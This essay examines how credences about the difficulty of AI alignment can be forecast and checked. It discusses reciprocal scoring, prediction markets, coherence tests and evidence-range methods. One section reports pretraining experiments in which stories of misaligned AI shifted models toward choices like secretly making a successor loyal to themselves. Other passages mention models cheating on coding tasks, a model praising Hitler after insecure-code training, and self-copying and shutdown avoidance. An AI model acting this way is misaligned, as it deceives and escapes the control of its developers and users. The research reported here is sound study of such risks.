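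If they are right, the executive loses nothing by having no credence about her decision. She needs the risk given high effort and the risk given low effort, and Ramsey noted that we can have a credence in one thing given another without a definite credence in the second. If she says that the risk is 38% because her company will never make the effort, she is predicting her own decision as though she had no control over it.

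The argument covers only decisions that a person is making now. Ramsey allowed that people can wonder whether they will keep a resolution, as long as they think of their future selves almost as somebody else. A company planning its safety work for 2030 should therefore consider how often it has abandoned such plans before. The argument is also harder to apply to companies, because hardly anyone in one decides alone. Most employees have to predict what their colleagues will do, just as an outsider would.

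This barely weakens the claim that probabilities about how hard alignment is are meaningful. At most, a probability may not make sense for a small class of propositions about what I am choosing at this moment, and that class doesn't include propositions about how a training method would affect a given system.

### Warnings in the training data

Conditional forecasts solve the problem only if forecasts affect the outcome solely through people's choices. Forecasts about AI might also affect it directly, because language models learn from internet text, some of which predicts that AI will turn against people. A model trained on many such predictions might learn to behave like the AI systems they describe. Alex Turner's 2025 essay *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* called for experiments on this, and for quick action if the effect proved strong, to avoid "creating evil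 AI because some folks worried that AI would be evil". A reader who agreed with the essay wanted a prominent disclaimer so that nobody would conclude that people shouldn't have written the warnings.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test. It compared four language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and the training text differed mainly in what it said about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, along with fiction about sinister machines. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news stories, research papers and film plots. One model's documents described AI systems that misbehaved, and the other's described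 AI systems that faced similar temptations and behaved well.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. Of these situations, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the artificial documents covered situations like them. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and the researchers wrote no documents for them.

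| What the model read | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The stories of well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which extended to questions the stories didn't cover. The evidence that warnings do harm is weaker. Adding stories of misbehaviour raised the share of misaligned choices by only 6 points on the questions that resembled them, and not at all on the others. Removing discussion of AI lowered the share on both sets, but this removed descriptions of every kind, including neutral ones, so it doesn't show that pessimistic forecasts were the cause. A model choosing at random would also pick the misaligned action half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close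 to chance.

The models then received the kind of further training that developers use to make a model helpful and safe. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the one that had read ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model that had read the extra stories of misbehaviour now did better than the one that hadn't. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. However, adding such stories only near the end of the initial training did leave a lasting increase in misaligned choices. They trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

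Multiple-choice answers also differ greatly from what an AI system does on a real task. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a test of the same documents on a larger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 stories about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. All three were then trained on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, they scored in the expected order, though the differences were smaller.

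The pattern disappeared in more realistic tests. OpenAI had the models hold conversations, some based on real ones in which earlier models had been deceptive, and found no consistent difference between the copy that had read good stories and the copy that had read bad ones. Both did at least slightly better on most of these tests than the copy that had read neither, perhaps because any reading about alignment made the subject more prominent. When the models acted as agents, for example on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, all three averaged about the same. These results don't rule out a larger effect from text that a model reads throughout training, because the documents may have been too few or come too late.

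Even the larger effects in Tice and colleagues' experiment came from about five billion tokens of specially written text. A published forecast of "70%" adds only a sentence or two to the training data, so the forecaster can safely ignore its effect on models. Training data matters more when forecasting how a particular model will behave, because developers choose that data. A forecast that specifies the training method and the effort but not the data may omit something that changes the answer.

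## Ways to check credences without an answer key

One way to check people's credences about alignment is to score them on nearer-term questions, such as how a particular model will behave after particular training. These forecasts are easier to check than forecasts of how hard alignment is, because anyone with enough computing power can train the model and see what it does.

### Nearer questions

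In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 5,000 such questions. In each, the forecaster gives a probability that training one of 17 language models on one of 32 sets of examples will make the model clearly worse in one of 16 ways, such as flattering users or deceiving them. To find the answers, the researchers trained the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind of misbehaviour. In one, a user says that putting all their savings into high-risk investments is bold and smart, and the misaligned answer is to agree enthusiastically.

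Leading AI systems were poor at predicting the results. On a test set balanced so that half the answers were yes, Anthropic's Fable 5 was right 51% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 49%, about the same as chance. A more elaborate method, which was right 70% of the time, uses an AI model to read the training examples and rate how strongly and how broadly they encourage misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula combines these ratings with how often that misbehaviour appeared in other models and how prone to it the model being tested was before training. The method's Brier score was 0.134. Answering 22% every time would have scored about 0.17, since about 22% of the original test questions had the answer yes.

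Researchers found that training a model to write insecure code also made it praise Hitler and express a wish to harm humans. Before publishing, they asked AI safety researchers how surprising various results would be, and the safety researchers rated the real ones "highly surprising", according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. Anyone who had predicted those results would have earned some trust in their predictions about how models generalize from training, which is part of what makes alignment easy or hard.

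These questions share most of the advantages of trivia. They are precise, they resolve soon, and there are thousands of them, although many involve the same model or the same examples and so provide less evidence than their number suggests. But someone still has to infer from the answers how hard it is to align advanced AI. When Chen and colleagues used their method to remove suspect examples from a real set of training conversations, the resulting models usually gave fewer misaligned answers to the multiple-choice questions but behaved little better in open-ended conversations. If multiple-choice answers are an uncertain guide to how the same model talks, they are presumably a worse guide to how hard it is to align superintelligence.

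Conditional credences link a near-term event to the distant question, and they are themselves judgements. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* gives the example of someone who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%. This person gives some earlier event a 20% chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 6.2% if the event happens and 29.7% if it doesn't. These numbers are consistent, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. If the event is due by 2030, we can score the 20% then, but the 6.2% and the 29.7% will be as hard to check in 2030 as the 25% is now.

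The institute spent eight weeks in 2023 looking for nearer-term questions whose answers would bring two groups' estimates closer together. Eleven participants were worried about AI and eleven were sceptical, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of participants' estimates from 22.7 points to 21.5. The worried participants would learn most from questions about alignment research, and the sceptics from demonstrations of lethal technology or of AI seeking power.

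This is discouraging but perhaps unsurprising. As the institute points out, if a single question could settle most of a large disagreement, the people involved would probably have found it already and would disagree less. Better questions help somewhat. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and came up with 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then gave the probabilities needed to calculate how informative each question was about the risk of extinction from AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the average question from the interviews that resolves in 2030 was nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. But this measures how far people expect an answer to change their minds, and they may be wrong about how far it should.

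Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the general problem as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. They suggest collecting early-warning signs that are each strongly connected to the long-run outcome but only weakly to each other, which would reduce the effect of any one mistaken link. But a forecaster could still predict every sign well and be wrong about what the signs imply for the outcome. In the existential risk tournament, people's accuracy on the early questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

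### Predicting other forecasters

Another approach is to ask the distant question itself but score each forecast against other people's forecasts instead of the answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing people with good forecasting records into two groups and rewarding each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. The scores are ready as soon as everyone has answered, even if the question will never resolve. If people expect the other group to work out the right answer, the best way to predict that group's forecast is to work out the answer themselves.

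To test this, the researchers needed questions whose answers would become known. In early June 2021, they asked people online to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They told one group that the most accurate would win $100, another that the $100 would go to those who came closest to a panel of superforecasters, and a control group that it would go to people drawn at random. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained, plus 17 superforecasters.

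| Basis for the prize | People | Error of central forecast | Error of whole range | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Closeness to the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters, closeness to the outcome | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

The errors are medians, in standard deviations from the control group's average, and lower is better. The control group's own median is below zero because a few terrible forecasts raise its average. On the main measure, which uses only each person's central forecast, people who tried to match the superforecasters did as well as people who tried to match the outcome (p = 0.40). On the second measure, which also uses the high and low ends of each forecast, the people matching superforecasters did slightly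 worse (p = 0.03). Both groups beat the controls on both measures.

So people can be about as accurate when they try to predict what good forecasters will say as when they try to predict the truth. But everyone in this experiment could look up yesterday's oil price or last week's case numbers, and would expect a superforecaster to do the same. The question of how hard alignment is has no such figure for everyone to start from.

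Karger and colleagues give an example of what might go wrong. Anna, Bob and Charlie have to forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They would say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious work. If all three say zero, they win, and anyone who changes to a better answer loses the prize. The same is true of 100 million and 500 million, so the prize alone gives them no reason to do the work.

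Lazy answers stop earning rewards if Anna always works hard and the others know that someone will. Bob and Charlie must then match her answer of 500 million, which they can do only by working hard themselves. This assumes that everyone who works hard will reach the same answer, but people who have worked on alignment for years still disagree.

A more serious weakness is that if everyone's evidence is wrong in the same direction, forecasters will all agree on a wrong answer and get full marks. In the mathematical model behind the method, each forecaster's evidence is instead scattered around the true answer, and more effort reduces the scatter. Each forecaster then does best by reporting what their own evidence indicates.

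The superforecasters' 2.3% for AI's gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad shows how this could happen. Someone who had also said 2.3% would have matched them perfectly but had a Brier score of 0.95. Someone who had said 60% would have had a much better Brier score, 0.16, but a penalty of 0.33 for differing from the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute found that using the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions by about one standard deviation. A median cancels errors that differ from person to person, but it can't cancel an error that most people share.

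A forecaster also has a reason to leave out anything that the others don't know. To reduce this problem, Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of discovering an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This may work well for facts, which people tend to accept once they find them. But everyone on the other team may already know an unusual argument about alignment and reject it, in which case a forecaster who finds it convincing scores best by ignoring it.

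Unlike ordinary scoring, the method can score forecasts about situations that never happen. Karger and colleagues asked two teams of a dozen excellent forecasters how many Americans would die of Covid-19 under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Most of these forecasts could never be compared with an outcome, because the government would not adopt the policies in that form, but each team could still be scored on how well it predicted the other team's forecasts. Similarly, forecasts of the risk from AI if developers put little effort into alignment could be scored even if developers put in a lot.

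### What the tournament found

The existential risk tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions that resolve after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute compared the top fifth of each group by reciprocal score to the whole group.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Their top fifth | AI experts | Their top fifth |
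|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| AI causes human extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

In both groups, the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts thought AI was less dangerous than the rest did. If that skill correlates with accuracy about AI, we should lower our estimates of the danger, and divide the experts' probability of extinction by about 12. Hadshar cites evidence that scores for this skill, called reciprocal scores, correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether they do on long-range ones.

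There are other explanations. The experts' top fifth was only five people. The superforecasters outscored the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have discussed forecasts with each other a lot, so they may simply know each other's opinions.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. People often overestimate how much others agree with them. Someone with an unusually high estimate of the risk would then predict others' views badly and get a low score, even if the estimate was right. These scores are decent evidence about who understands forecasters' opinions, but much weaker evidence about who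 understands AI.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had recommended this sort of caution. They call measures based on other people's judgements "silver-standard", and would trust them only where they demonstrably reduce noise or bias, or help predict things that people can check.

### A market that pays out without a result

In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) try to solve two of these problems, forecasters' laziness and their temptation to hide what only they know. People who are paid only for agreeing will report what they think everyone knows and leave out their private information. So Srinivasan and colleagues compare each forecast with one by somebody who has more information.

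Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast the market closes with a fixed probability, say 5%, so nobody knows who will be last. The last few people get a flat fee. Everyone before them gets a payment that depends on whether they moved the market towards the final forecast. If the market stood at p, a forecaster moved it to q, and the final forecast is r, the payment is

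r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

For example, someone who moves the market from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the final forecast is 80% and loses 0.17 if it is 40%. Someone who leaves it at 50% earns nothing either way. So if everyone lazily repeats the opening number, nobody earns anything, which is an improvement on Anna, Bob and Charlie's prize. The last forecaster has seen everybody else's forecast, so the final forecast can take into account what each of them knew.

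Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if everyone else is honest, each forecaster does best by being honest too. The proof requires that:

- all the forecasters are rational, don't mind risk, and know this about each other;
- they would all give the same probabilities if they had the same evidence;
- different pieces of evidence would lead a forecaster to different probabilities;
- once the truth is given, one person's evidence says nothing further about another's.

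Theorists make nearly the same assumptions about ordinary prediction markets. But an ordinary market eventually pays according to what happened, so people lose money if the assumptions fail and the price is wrong. Here the final forecast would be wrong too, and the market would reward everyone who had moved towards it.

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people who start from the same probabilities can't go on disagreeing once their opinions are common knowledge. At least one of these assumptions seems false for alignment. By the end of the institute's 2023 project, the sceptics and the worried participants could summarize each other's arguments well, but the sceptics still put the risk at 0.12% and the worried participants at 20%.

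The assumption about independent evidence is also doubtful, because people who work on alignment have often read the same things. Suppose five forecasters have each read the same essay, which is 2 to 1 evidence that alignment is hard, and each treats the others' forecasts as independent evidence. Starting from even odds, they will push the market to 2⁵ = 32 to 1, or 97%, when the essay supports only 67%. A sixth forecaster who doesn't know they all read the same essay will probably confirm the 97%.

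Srinivasan and colleagues describe the experimental evidence on related methods as limited and mixed. A market like this might help pool what many people know about alignment, but it is a poor way to discover that they are all mistaken.

### Whether credences fit together

We can detect some errors without knowing the outcome or other people's opinions. Suppose someone gives 70% to "alignment is hard" in one survey and 70% to "alignment is not hard" in another. Whatever the truth, one of these credences has a squared error of 0.09 and the other 0.49, for a total of 0.58. Answering 50% both times would have given a total of 0.50, so we know it would have been better even though we don't know how hard alignment is.

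Longer arguments allow more checks. Carlsmith gave his first four premises 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%, each on the supposition that the earlier ones were true. The probability that all four are true is the product of these numbers, about 14%. Someone who accepts all four numbers but puts that probability at 2% has made a mistake, although we can't tell from this check whether it is in the 2% or in one of the four numbers.

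The same check works on the tournament's figures. Hadshar reports a follow-up survey in which superforecasters gave a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, and 1% if AGI arrives by 2070. Someone who held both credences could give AGI by 2070 a probability of at most 22.5%, because any higher probability multiplied by 1% would exceed 0.225%. For the experts, whose figures were 2% and 6%, the limit is about a third.

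The sceptics in the institute's 2023 project gave a median probability of 90% that AI will outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. This can be consistent with a limit of 22.5%, because the date is thirty years later, the definition is different, and the medians come from different sets of people. But an individual who gave all these answers should be able to explain what they expect to happen between 2070 and 2100 to make AI so much more likely.

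Consistency checks work just as well for alignment as for trivia, because they don't require knowing the answer. They do require clear questions, since a person who seems inconsistent may have understood "hard" in two different ways. They also catch only people whose own credences conflict. Someone who gives 10% to "alignment is hard" and 90% to "alignment is not hard" passes, and so does someone who gives the reverse.

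### How much a credence should move

Coherence also restricts how credences change. If a rational person expected to be more worried about alignment next year, on average, they would have a reason to be more worried now. So the average of the credences they might have later must equal the one they have today. (A pessimist whose credence falls a little in every quiet year doesn't break this rule, provided that a disaster would have raised it enough to balance the falls.)

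In 2021 the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin used this to work out how much a credence should move. They measured movement by the squared change in the credence, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at certainty. Suppose that someone's credence is p now and will be q later, and write E for the average over everything that might happen in between. Since E[q] = p,

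E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p²

and

E[p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = E[q²] − p².

The left side of the first equation is the expected movement, and the left side of the second is the expected reduction in uncertainty. For a rational person the two are therefore equal. For example, if someone at 50% is about to see evidence that will move them to either 10% or 90%, the movement will be 0.4² = 0.16, and their uncertainty will fall by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.09. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) points out that this equality gives the right amount of movement even if we don't know what evidence the person received.

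Suppose that over a few years someone's credence that alignment is hard goes from 0.3 to 0.5, back to 0.3, up to 0.5 and back to 0.3. Each change is 0.2, or 0.04 when squared, so the total movement is 4 × 0.04 = 0.16. The uncertainty is 0.21 at both the beginning and the end, so the four changes have not reduced it.

That looks like overreaction to the news but doesn't prove it, because the two quantities are equal only on average. A rational person at 30% can have up to a 60% chance of rising to 50%, since 60% of 50% is 30%. By similar reasoning, a rational person at 50% can have up to a 71% chance of falling back to 30%. The whole path can therefore have a probability of up to (0.6 × 0.714)², or about 18%. Among a hundred rational people, about 18 might zigzag like this because the evidence pointed first one way and then the other, and a critic who searched for such cases would find them.

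To show a fault, we need many paths that nobody has selected for their zigzags. For each path, we subtract the reduction in uncertainty from the movement, then check whether the average difference is clearly above zero. The paths should also concern unrelated questions, because a hundred people who zigzag about alignment after reading the same news provide little more evidence than one.

Careless reporting can also look like overreaction. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) describes applying such tests to AI agents and discusses this problem. If each reported credence contains random noise with a standard deviation of σ, the noise adds 2σ² to the average movement at every step and nothing to the reduction in uncertainty. If a person's real credence never changes but their reports vary by about 10 points, their total movement over four steps would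 average 4 × 0.02 = 0.08, half as much as in the example. Credences about alignment may also show false movement because people may mean something different by "hard" after each new model.

This test doesn't require knowing how hard alignment is, so it suits questions that may never resolve. But it is easy to pass. Someone who has said 1% every year since 2015 passes, because they show no movement and no reduction in uncertainty, and the difference between the two is zero. Someone who has said 99% every year also passes, even though at least one of them is badly wrong.

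### Doing without a single probability

Some critics would rather have people report more than one number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) argues that a single number mixes up randomness with ignorance. He imagines that you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence supports a star to the degree 1/6, which he calls Belief. Two sides are blank, so at most four could have a star, and the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Based only on the sides you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

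Lohn suggests asking experts for three numbers that add up to one: how strongly the evidence supports catastrophe, how strongly it supports no catastrophe, and how much they don't know. For the die, the numbers are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is the first plus the third.

To see how to combine two experts, suppose that they give [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7], based on independent evidence. A method called Dempster's rule has four steps:

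1. Add up the ways in which the evidence can support catastrophe. Both experts' evidence may do so, or one expert's may while the other is ignorant. This gives 0.045 × 0.06 + 0.045 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.076.
2. Do the same for no catastrophe, which gives 0.408. The experts are both ignorant to the degree 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.
3. The remaining 0.026 is conflict, where one expert's evidence supports catastrophe and the other's supports the opposite.
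4. Discard the conflict and divide everything else by 1 − 0.026, so that the total is one again.

The result is [0.078, 0.419, 0.503], so Belief in catastrophe is about 8% and Plausibility is about 58%. Lohn derived the two experts' numbers from probabilities of 15% and 20% by assuming that each expert was 30% reliable. Other assumptions about them give very different results.

| What the rest of the 15% and 20% means | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
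|---|---|---|
| The experts don't know | 32% | 100% |
| The experts have evidence against catastrophe | 4% | 4% |
| The same, but each expert is only 30% reliable | 8% | 58% |

This is a good reason to ask experts what they mean. Lohn shows that a sceptic who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance and a worried expert who gives it 25% could agree completely on how strong the evidence for it is, and differ only over the evidence against it and how much they don't know. In that case, more arguments for catastrophe would not address their disagreement.

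But the method has problems of its own, several of which Lohn acknowledges. It has competing rules for combining experts' judgments. Yager's rule, for example, counts conflict as ignorance, which raises the Plausibility in the second row from 4% to 32%. Some combinations lead to paradoxes. Lohn also converts the three numbers to a probability by dividing the evidence for catastrophe by all the evidence, for and against. By that formula, an expert with slight evidence for catastrophe and none against it would have to give a probability of 100%.

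Answers given as a Belief and a Plausibility are also harder to check than a probability. A forecaster who always gives a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 100% can never be wrong, but tells us nothing. Lohn replies that the main purpose is to think and communicate more clearly about the risk, rather than to be accurate. That is a reasonable aim, but it gives us no further reason to accept the trust claim.

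The usual reply to proposals like this is that people who have to act must still weigh the possibilities. In the earlier example about developers, high effort was worth making only if the credence that alignment is hard was above about 29%. A range of 8% to 58% falls on both sides of that threshold, so developers can't use it to decide. They will still act as if their credence were above 29% if they make the effort, or below it if they don't.

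A defender of ranges can answer that developers could instead follow a rule, such as preparing for the worst case that is still plausible. This may suit a government that can't agree on a number. But the less anyone knows about a danger, the more plausible it counts as under this rule, so the rule would recommend expensive precautions against almost anything nobody has studied.

A range of probabilities is often enough to make a decision, because every number in it supports the same choice. The tournament's superforecasters and experts gave probabilities of extinction from AI that differed by a factor of about eight. When Hadshar and the institute asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 among threats to humanity, each group gave the largest share to AI.
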